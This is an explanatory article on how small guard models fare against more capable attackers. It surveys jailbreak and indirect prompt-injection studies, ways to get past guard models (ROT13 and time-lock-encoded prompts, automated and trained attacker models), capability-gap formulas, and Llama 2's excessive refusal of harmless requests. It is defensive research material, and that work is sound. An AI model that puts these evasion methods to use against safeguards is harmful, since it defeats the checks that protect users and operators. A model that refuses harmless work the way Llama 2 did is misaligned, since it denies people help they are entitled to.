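# How small guardrail models fare against attackers far more capable than themselves

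## What guard models do, and what makes an attacker more capable

A guard model, or guardrail model, is a classifier that reads what people send to an AI system, or what the system sends back, and decides whether to block it. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents put guard models around a larger model, called the protected model, as an extra layer of defence. Developers also train the protected model itself to refuse harmful requests, but in the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that this training is not currently robust enough to rely on.

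Most guard models are much smaller than the models they protect. Their attackers may be human experts who can spend weeks on an attack, or AI systems as capable as the protected model. Whether a small guard can withstand such an attacker depends partly on what the guard has to do and on how the attacker is more capable.

### Where a guard model sits

A guard model reads content and labels it safe or unsafe, sometimes adding which rule the content breaks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis explains in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that a guard model does not chat or carry out tasks. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the protected model does, so blocking the prompt also saves the compute needed to answer it. An output guard reads the answer, which helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer.

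Chatbots show their answers word by word, which creates a practical difficulty for output guards. Anthropic's output guard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), estimates again after every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a set limit.

A guard that reads only one side of a conversation can miss an attack. If a user tells the chatbot to refer to a dangerous chemical as a food flavouring, for example, the answer may look like cookery when read alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt first and then reads the answer in batches alongside it. It cost about 50% more to run than the separate input and output guards it replaced.

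Guard models face two main kinds of attack. One is the jailbreak, an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its developer has forbidden. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs a method that works reliably at nearly every step.

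The attacker in a prompt injection is usually a third party who hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this "indirect" prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them, and may obey the hidden text.

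### Why guard models are usually small

A guard model has to screen all traffic, including the large volume that is harmless. Kramár and colleagues note that screening every interaction with a guard about as capable as the protected model could double the cost of the service. *PGuard* (2026) puts the cost of serving a second large model as a guard at up to 2.7 times that of the protected model alone.

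Delay also matters. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system whose designers wanted nine out of ten guard calls to finish within 100 milliseconds, so that users would not notice the delay. The guard emits a single token, allow or block, and spends nearly all its time reading the prompt. The system rejects prompts above a length limit, 2.1% of traffic, without running the guard.

Guards tend to be small. The openly available ones in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) range from 86 million to 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A linear probe needs even less compute. It is a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway while processing a prompt, so the probe adds almost no extra computation. Google has used what it learned about probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini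 model.

Many designs avoid choosing between low compute and accuracy by arranging guards in a cascade. Kramár and colleagues use a probe to score each prompt against two limits. The system allows prompts at or below the lower limit, treats those at or above the upper limit as attacks, and sends the rest to a larger model that needs more compute. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) similarly pairs a 0.8-billion-parameter guard for every request with a 4-billion-parameter guard for borderline cases. Cunningham and colleagues use a first stage that needs little compute and escalates about a tenth of traffic. Because that stage never refuses exchanges itself, it can tolerate far more false alarms than a guard working alone. A claim that "a small guard" stopped or missed an attack may therefore apply only to the first layer of a system with a larger model behind it.

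### Thresholds and false alarms

Guard models typically produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks traffic. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that the guard wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful traffic that it lets through. For any given guard, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

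Because harmful traffic is rare, even a guard with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its guard catches 95% of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The guard raises 95 true alarms, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent reoffending, gives a general rule for such cases. Divide the share of harmful cases caught by the false-positive rate, and call the result the likelihood ratio. If π is the share of all cases that are harmful, then at least half the alarms are right only when

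likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − π) / π.

When 1% of cases are harmful, the ratio has to reach 99. In the example above π is 0.01%, so the ratio has to reach 9,999, but the guard's ratio is 950. To reach 9,999 while still catching 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges, the guard would have to flag fewer than one harmless exchange in 10,500. Security engineers know this problem well from network intrusion detection. Stefan Axelsson described it in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still underestimates how low the false-alarm rate must be.

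The operator therefore has little room for caution. If a lower threshold let the same guard catch 99 harmful exchanges instead of 95 but raised the false-positive rate to 1%, the guard would also refuse about 9,000 more harmless requests. A medical or child-safety service might accept more false alarms than a general chatbot, but developers of general products tend to decide first how many false alarms they can tolerate, then set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set thresholds so that their guard would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits.

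The 95% in the example is the guard's catch rate on a fixed set of harmful exchanges. An attacker whose first prompt fails can write another, and will look for prompts the guard misses. A catch rate measured on ordinary harmful traffic may be a poor predictor of how well the guard does against such an attacker.

### Three advantages an attacker may have

An attacker can be "stronger" than a guard model in at least three ways, and it can have any one of these advantages without the others.

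**General ability.** A capable attacker can work out what probably triggered a refusal, or disguise a request in a way that the guard's training did not include. Knowledge of the subject also helps. A chemist, for example, can split a forbidden question into parts that each look like coursework. The capability gap is the attacker's general ability minus that of the target, the model under attack.

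**Attempts and computing power.** Persistence can stand in for skill. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers often report the attack success rate as the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeeded. This rate can rise simply because the attacker tried more often. For example, an attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this arithmetic to question how researchers report the rate.

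An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts, because two targets with the same rate on a single try can have very different rates after many. Suppose attacks on one target always succeed for 20% of harmful requests and never for the rest, while attacks on another have a 20% chance of succeeding on each try for every request. After 50 tries per request, the success rate is still 20% for the first target but close to 100% for the second.

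However, David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine a prompt injection before it works, so an operator who logs and investigates failed attempts may notice the attack early.

**Knowledge and access.** NIST sorts attackers by how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send queries and see the responses. Gray-box attacks lie in between. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities also learns more from each query than one who sees only the text. For guard models, it matters a lot whether the developer has published the model, because anyone who can download a guard can test attacks on a private copy, where the operator sees none of the failures. An adaptive attacker, who changes approach in response to the particular defence,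 benefits most from this access.

Studies often vary one of these advantages, and readers then cite them as if they had varied another. If a guard fails after 10,000 automated attempts, the test shows that it is vulnerable to persistence, but not whether a cleverer attacker would have needed only ten. When paid experts spend weeks attacking a system whose design they know, they have all three advantages, so the test cannot show which of them was responsible for the result. The same confusion occurs within single papers. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, in which one method had 392 chances at each request and the other had a single final output. The paper concluded that the first method was more effective, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two figures measured different things and could not support that conclusion.

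### Two opposed intuitions

One good reason to expect a small guard to do well is that judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike called this "a very general principle" in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay about supervising AI research rather than about guard models. By this reasoning, a guard can notice that somebody is asking how to make a nerve agent without knowing how to make one. It has only one question to answer, so its developer can devote all of its training to that question. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard of just 0.3 billion parameters, argues that training data and specialisation matter more than scale.

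The opposite intuition is that a small model cannot flag what it cannot understand. *Jailbroken* (2023) argued that "safety-capability parity" may be necessary, meaning that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise, attackers can exploit abilities that the model has and the safety mechanism lacks. A simple example is ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. If the protected model can read ROT13 and the guard cannot, the guard will not recognize a forbidden question written in it, but the model will still understand the question. Models acquire more abilities like this as they get larger.

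In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this worry. They use a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but takes a long, fixed amount of computing to open. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside the puzzle, then encodes it in the random choices that go into writing an ordinary-looking prompt. A protected model that runs for long enough can recover the instruction and follow it. Assuming that secure time-lock puzzles exist, a guard that runs significantly faster cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. Blocking everything that looks like code doesn't help either, because the prompt looks normal.

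The theorem proves that for some protected models, no fast input guard is good enough. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct for the proof may behave in a contrived way, and the proof doesn't give the odds that a given guard fails on a given chatbot. But its premise that the guard is less powerful than the protected model is realistic. If the guard were equally powerful, it would be unclear why anyone needs the protected model, and the guard might itself need guarding. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) similarly notes that in practice guards have to decide quickly on a fairly shallow reading, while the protected model can reason at length.

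A guard may not need to decode a message if it can recognise that somebody is using a code. Sharma and colleagues train their input guard to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the code conceals. But programmers and puzzle fans also send encoded text, so a rule like this adds false alarms, and an operator can tolerate only a limited number. The rule also doesn't help when a disguised message looks like ordinary text.

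The second intuition is about the gap between the guard and the protected model. The attacker's own ability matters only indirectly, because finding a disguise that the protected model can read and the guard cannot takes skill. A mediocre attacker who copies a good disguise from the internet has the same opportunity as the expert who invented it. If the first intuition is nearer the truth, what a guard was trained on should matter more than its size. If the second is nearer the truth, small guards should keep failing against capable attackers even after good training, and fail more often as the gap widens.

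## How attack success changes with the capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models attack one another to test whether attacks succeed more often as the capability gap widens. The targets were chat models that counter attacks by refusing, not guard models.

### How the study worked

The study used 22 attacker models and 29 targets, which made more than 600 pairs. The attackers were openly available models from five families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5), with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The same 22 models also served as targets, along with closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

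Chat models often refuse to attack other models, so a failed attack might reflect a refusal rather than a lack of ability. To rule this out, Panfilov and colleagues "unlocked" the attackers with a short round of extra training to remove their refusals. The training changed no model's overall exam score by more than four percentage points. The targets kept their safety training, and all received the same safety instructions.

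Each attacker model tried to persuade each target model to answer 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The researchers tried up to four published attack methods on each pair and kept the highest success rate. Attackers had up to 25 attempts at each request and needed only one to work. A separate model graded every answer.

The measure of ability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. Random guessing scores about 0.11 out of 1. The best attacker, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.62, and several closed targets scored higher than any attacker.

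An attacker's average success rate rose roughly in a straight line with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. More capable targets were also harder to break. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached 0.62, then fell rapidly once the target was more capable than every attacker.

### The formula

The obvious way to measure the gap is to subtract one exam score from the other. But a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 removes nearly all of a model's remaining errors, while a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 leaves most of them. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score with the logit function, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

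logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0.5 has odds of 1 and a logit of 0. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 and a logit of about 2.2. On the logit scale, the rise from 0.89 to 0.99 is 2.5 units, and the rise from 0.20 to 0.30 is about 0.5.

The capability gap is then

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the model of attack success is a straight line in logits:

logit(attack success) = k × gap + b

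The slope k sets how quickly success changes with the gap, and b sets how often attacks succeed when the two models have equal scores. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages, steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%. The researchers fitted a line to each target. For their overall forecast, they used a median line with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, leaving out four targets that the method fitted badly.

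Suppose an attacker that scores 0.62 faces a target that scores 0.30. Their logits are 0.49 and −0.85, so the gap is 1.34. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives 1.52, which is the logit of an 82% success rate. With equal scores, the gap would be zero and the success rate 31%. If the two models swapped roles, the gap would be −1.34 and the success rate about 4%.

In terms of odds, the same rule means that doubling the attacker's odds on the exam multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 2^1.73, or about 3.3. To succeed on half of the requests, an attacker needs exam odds about 1.6 times the target's. For example, it needs a score of 0.61 against a target that scores 0.50.

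### How well the curve fits

The evidence is stronger for the direction of this curve than for its height. An appendix to the paper lists k and b for 27 individual targets, four of which are badly fitted. Of the other 23, only one has a b as low as −0.79, and 19 have a positive b. The medians of the listed values are k = 1.45 and b = 1.23, which imply much higher success rates than this curve does.

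| Attacker's score | Target's score | Success with the overall line | Success with the medians of the single-target fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.30 | 82% | 96% |
| Equal | Equal | 31% | 77% |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 4% | 33% |

The right-hand column is closer to the paper's own summary that an attacker is highly effective as long as it is at least as capable as its target. At equal scores, the fits for those 23 targets give success rates from 18% for Llama 3.2 1B to 95% for Qwen2.5-32B, so 31% is a poor estimate for any particular pair.

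When the researchers fitted a curve only to Qwen2.5 targets, it closely matched the success rates against the Google and OpenAI models. The researchers also repeated one of the attack methods on 50 requests from ClearHarm, a test set about catastrophic risks. Every attacker did better on these requests than on HarmBench, but success still rose with the attacker's score, and the curves kept their shape. The height of the curve thus depends partly on the harmful requests chosen. It also depends on the attack method, since more effective methods let attackers overcome larger gaps.

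The single-target lines fit the most capable targets worst. They explain 62% to 82% of the variation in attack success against the Qwen2.5 models, but only 29% for OpenAI's o3 and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the attackers were weaker than these two targets, so the data cover only one side of the curve. Their slopes, 1.01 and 1.18, are also shallower than the overall line's, so success against them fell more slowly as the gap widened.

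All of these success rates are for up to 25 attempts, and there may be no simple way to convert them to a different number of attempts. Earlier work reported that success grows with the number of attempts according to a power law, which would make such conversions possible. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found no fixed power law in its tests on open models of intermediate size. It attributes part of the apparent pattern to the limited size of the test set, where the few hardest requests determine the success rate after many attempts. An attacker with 10,000 attempts could therefore do much better than the curve suggests, but we can't estimate how much better from the curve.

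### Targets that resist far stronger attackers

Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama targets out of the overall line: the three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B. All four resisted much more capable attackers. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored only 0.21 on the exam. Against the best attacker, the overall line predicts a success rate of about 91%, but the line fitted to Llama 2 7B alone predicts about 12%. Even that line fits poorly, because the success rate against this model was only weakly related to the attacker's ability.

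These exceptions show that a small model with little general knowledge can resist a much more capable attacker. The researchers suggest that safety training is the reason. Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training, meaning practice against attacks. The Llama 2 models are known for refusing even some harmless requests. An attack success rate counts only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Some of Llama 2's resistance may therefore come from excessive refusal, which in a guard could cause more false alarms than an operator would accept.

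Later Llama models lost this resistance and returned to the general trend. Exam scores can stand in for a model's ability to resist attacks only if developers give their models roughly similar amounts of safety training. Panfilov and colleagues would have preferred a direct measure, such as the computing power used for safety training, but developers rarely publish one.

### A 2026 test with prompt injection

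Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since tested newer models with a different kind of attack, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They built 100 scenarios in which an AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task for its user. The attacker hides text in a tool's output and succeeds if the agent then makes a particular tool call unrelated to the task. Most of these calls would be harmless, because the researchers wanted to test whether a model sticks to its user's instructions separately from whether it recognises something dangerous.

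Sixteen copies of the attacker model worked on each scenario and shared notes and results. They could test up to 320 injections on the target, and the researchers also reported results for the first 150. The table compares the weakest and strongest of four Gemini attackers.

| Target | Success within 150 tries, Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Success within 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|
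| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% |

The stronger attacker did better against all seven targets, which supports the main finding of Panfilov and colleagues. With the full 320 tries, Gemini 4 Argon's attacks on itself succeeded in 34% of scenarios. Most of the difference between attackers comes from Argon. Averaged across the targets, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash were equally good attackers, and 3.8 Flash was only slightly better.

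A single value of b also cannot describe every target. When each Gemini model attacked itself, so that the gap was zero, the success rate within 150 tries was 83% for 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. The three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, are exceptions in the opposite direction from the early Llamas. They do well on standard tests of ability, but even the weakest attacker succeeded against them more than 90% of the time.

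Kurakin and colleagues ranked the Gemini models by general capability but did not fit a curve to a measured gap, so their study provides no alternative formula. They also switched off the safety classifiers and other external defences that normally surround Gemini, so the attacks tested only the target models' own resistance, as in the earlier study.

### What makes a strong attacker

General ability explains much of an attacker's strength, but some kinds of ability may matter more than others. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more closely with exam scores in the social sciences, in which they include psychology, health and philosophy, than with scores in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, as human con artists do.

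That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. There were only 22 attackers, and all the correlations were high because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others. A multiple-choice psychology exam also does not test whether a model can persuade anyone. The STEM scores may have been noisier, which would weaken their correlation with attack success even if STEM skill mattered just as much. Models had to answer without reasoning step by step first, which probably matters more for calculations than for psychology questions. Unlocking also shifted some STEM scores by as much as 18 percentage points, but scores in the other subjects by at most 8.

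Kurakin and colleagues link success at prompt injection to a different skill, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. They compared five attackers' success with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of that skill. Gemini 4 Argon had by far the highest score and was also the best attacker. Among the others, success followed the scores less closely. GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Kimi K3 scored 32%, but they were about equally successful. Persuading a chatbot to answer a forbidden question may draw on different abilities than getting an agent to follow an injected instruction.

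Experience can partly make up for a lack of ability. Kurakin and colleagues gave some attackers a library of strategies that had worked before. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked itself, the library raised its success rate from 9% to 27%. Gemini 4 Argon gained almost nothing from the ready-made library. But when it could record its own successes and reuse them in later scenarios, its success rate against 3.8 Flash rose from 65% to 95%. An exam score taken before the attack does not measure this kind of learning.

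Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) found in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* that reasoning models can attack other models autonomously, though some are much better at it than others.

### Small attackers and special training

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework might miss the effect of training a model specifically to attack, because such training could make it a much better attacker without changing its exam score. They noted at the time that attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer ones.

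Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained a small attacker to test their defences. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for attacks that worked, based on a grading model's score for how fully the target had complied. They trained a separate copy against each target on only 15 harmful requests, then tested it on 83 new ones. Each training run took about five hours on a single graphics processor.

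The trained attacker succeeded on 94% to 100% of the new requests against three targets with 4 to 20 billion parameters and no extra defences. A fixed set of ready-made attacks had succeeded on only 32% to 38% of similar requests. So an attacker does not have to be large or up to date to break a chat model.

Training was probably not the only reason for the difference. The trained attacker had 40 attempts at each request and could revise them after reading the target's replies, while the fixed set contained one attack per request. The untrained 7B model was also quite capable. Han and colleagues used it to replace ready-made attacks that had failed when they were preparing their training data, and continued until they had working attacks for more than 90% of the training requests. A fair test of what training added would give the untrained model the same 40 attempts.

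*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test, with a much larger attacker. OpenAI trained a copy of GPT-5.5 to find prompt injections, with about as much computing power as it uses for a comparable stage of training for its main models, and compared it with ordinary GPT-5.5. Both attackers could try attacks on the target before submitting one, and the trained model succeeded more often with the same number of tries. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two made similar progress at first, but ordinary GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks while the trained model kept finding new attacks. Both began as the same model, so general ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

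Training also helps the target, and an exam score would not show how either side was trained. In the study by Han and colleagues, new attackers trained specifically against each defence-trained target succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time, according to the detailed results. The main text gives lower figures for the weaker of the two defences. Wallace and colleagues report that their trained attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on that attacker's attacks.

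### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues also used their curve to predict how human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, will fare against future models. They did not test any human attackers, but assumed that a human would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro and held that score fixed while the targets improved. The overall line then gives the human a success rate of 31% against a model with the same score, 11% against one that scores 0.95, and less than 1% against one that scores 0.99. They conclude that human attacks will become less effective as models overtake people, and that developers will have to rely more on automated testing.

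The size of this decline depends heavily on which curve is right. The medians of the single-target fits would put the same three success rates at 77%, 53% and 9%.

The choice of scale matters even more. The researchers compared four measures of the gap, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores fitted best, by a small margin. They chose the logit instead because they expected it to work better for models near the top of the exam, where they had little data. On the log-ratio scale, a human who scores 0.898 can never be more than 0.11 units behind, even if the target gets every question right, whereas on the logit scale the gap grows without limit as the target approaches a perfect score. Much of the predicted collapse in human success therefore comes from an assumption about near-perfect scores that the study could barely test.

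Recent results are consistent with the forecast but do little to test it. Kurakin and colleagues report that prompt injections written by people in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from the same competition against GPT-5.6, and none worked. But the attackers had written them for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to the new ones. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection, so its greater general ability may not explain why the attacks failed.

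People may also be better attackers than their assumed exam score suggests. A person who finds a trick on one request can use it on the next, whereas the attackers in the study by Panfilov and colleagues started afresh each time. Gemini 4 Argon's results improved greatly when it could reuse its own successes, which suggests that leaving out such reuse is a serious omission.

### From chat models to guard models

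The curve gives only an uncertain prediction for small guards. If a guard scored 0.11 on MMLU-Pro, which is no better than chance, the overall line would predict that an attacker scoring 0.62 would succeed more than 97% of the time. However, a guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot really take the test, so any score for it would be a guess. It also does a different job from the models in the study, which could make the prediction too high or too low.

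A weak guard may be easier to defeat than a weak chat model. When a weak chat model complies with a harmful request, its answer may be too poor to count as harmful, so the attack still fails. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier research that observed this in weaker models. A guard's weakness doesn't reduce the quality of the answer, because the answer comes from the model it protects.

Other differences favour the guard. An attacker's prompt has to get past the guard and also make the protected model comply, and a disguise that works on one may not work on the other. Results from the early Llama models also suggest that a guard's specialised training could matter more than its general ability, although operators could not accept a guard that refused requests as readily as Llama 2 did.

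Guards may also give attackers less to learn from. In most of Panfilov and colleagues' methods, the attacker read the target's reply before trying again, and a refusal can contain clues about what to change. A guard can just block the prompt. Kurakin and colleagues tested one kind of feedback by letting Gemini 3.8 Flash read its target's private reasoning. This raised its success rate within 150 tries from 27% to 39% against a copy of itself, and from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon. A guard loses this advantage if attackers can download it.

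## Whether larger models are harder to manipulate

More capable targets were harder to break in the study by Panfilov and colleagues. This may be because ability itself makes a model resistant, or because developers train their most capable models more carefully. If ability itself protects a model, a small guard starts at a disadvantage that its training has to overcome. Several researchers have tested whether size or ability predicts the result by running the same attackers, or the same attacks, against many general-purpose models, and their findings conflict.

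### Two public competitions

The security company Gray Swan AI invited the public to hijack AI agents by indirect prompt injection, which meant hiding instructions in emails, files or web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker used a spoofed marketing email to try to make an assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

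Participants saw random aliases instead of the models' names, and most models faced 130 to 160 different people, so the attackers were roughly the same for each model. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any guard models.

Of all attack attempts, 0.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. Across all attempts, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

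Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

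However, 13 models are too few to rule out a strong link. The usual 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so greater ability could help a lot or hurt slightly.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger Gray Swan competition, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More capable models again tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there were too many exceptions for capability to be a reliable guide. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

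### Attacks that work on many models

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. The same asymmetry appeared in the 2025 competition.

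The researchers suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while weaker models also fall for simpler tricks. Selection probably also explains part of the pattern, since only an unusually strong attack can beat Opus 4.5. Either way, an attacker who breaks the strongest model can reuse the attack widely, while one who practises only on a weak model may learn little that works on a strong one. Size alone did not make a model hard to attack. Qwen3 VL, with 235 billion parameters, was the easiest target in the rerun, where 53% of the attacks succeeded against it.

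*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models against the same 210 attacks, the strongest of 194,331 collected from players of an online hacking game. Larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family when both answered without reasoning first. Security did correlate with general ability, though the two most capable models ranked only 8th and 14th in security. Some of that correlation may come from safeguards that vendors add to their closed models and that the researchers could not remove.

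### Agents steered by shops and websites

Ability helped much more clearly in a different kind of test. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI shopping agents in nine simulated online marketplaces, where each task had exactly one best product for the user. The researchers ran every task in two versions of the marketplace, with the same products and prices. One was neutral, and the other promoted randomly chosen inferior products through eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement, scarcity messages and charges that appear late in the purchase. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version but only 17.3% in the version with promotions.

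The table shows how often OpenAI's models bought the best product in the steered version of a general retail store.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Bought the best product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (three sizes) | Not varied | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Low | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 90.0% |

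Resistance to steering rose with each recent generation, with model size within the GPT-5.6 family (Luna, Terra, Sol), and with reasoning effort. Sol at low effort always bought the best product in the neutral store, so steering, not task difficulty, caused its failures in the steered store.

The advantage disappeared in a larger store with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. Sol at high effort bought the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of 50 steered runs. It stopped on the first page every time. Li and colleagues then had the agents write down the user's criteria before browsing and gave them a tool for checking the evidence before buying. With this procedure, Sol's success rate in the large store rose from 0% to 80%. In the ordinary store, Terra's at low effort rose from 11.7% to 66.7%, higher than that of the larger model, Sol, at the same effort without the procedure.

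*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), another study of manipulative websites, found the opposite trend. It tested agents on "dark patterns", which are deceptive designs such as preselected add-ons or pop-ups that urge the visitor to hurry. The designs worked on Qwen2.5-VL 38.5% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 73.7% at 72 billion. People fell for them 31% of the time.

The smallest Qwen model may have looked safe because it could do so little. It completed only 11.7% of the tasks, so in roughly half or more of its attempts it neither finished the task nor fell for the trick. The 72-billion-parameter model completed 38.6%.

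The two studies also score incompetence in opposite ways. Cuvin and colleagues count how often a trick works, so an agent that gets lost on the website appears resistant. Li and colleagues count how often the agent buys the best product, so the same agent would appear easy to steer. This difference could produce opposite trends even if susceptibility to manipulation did not change with model size. The neutral stores in *CAVEAT* guard against misreading incompetence this way by showing what an agent can do when nobody is steering it.

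### Small models under pressure from users

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, tested 19 models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on a simpler task. Each model read a claim from a US government climate assessment and chose one of four labels for how confident scientists are in it, from "low" to "very high". In some versions, the user pressed for a wrong answer, for example by saying that several researchers considered the evidence limited and asking the model to rate the claim accordingly.

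Resistance to this appeal to authority did not rise steadily with size. These are the results when the models saw only the claim, without supporting evidence:

| Model | Parameters | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 billion | 54.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 7.4% |
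| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 36% |

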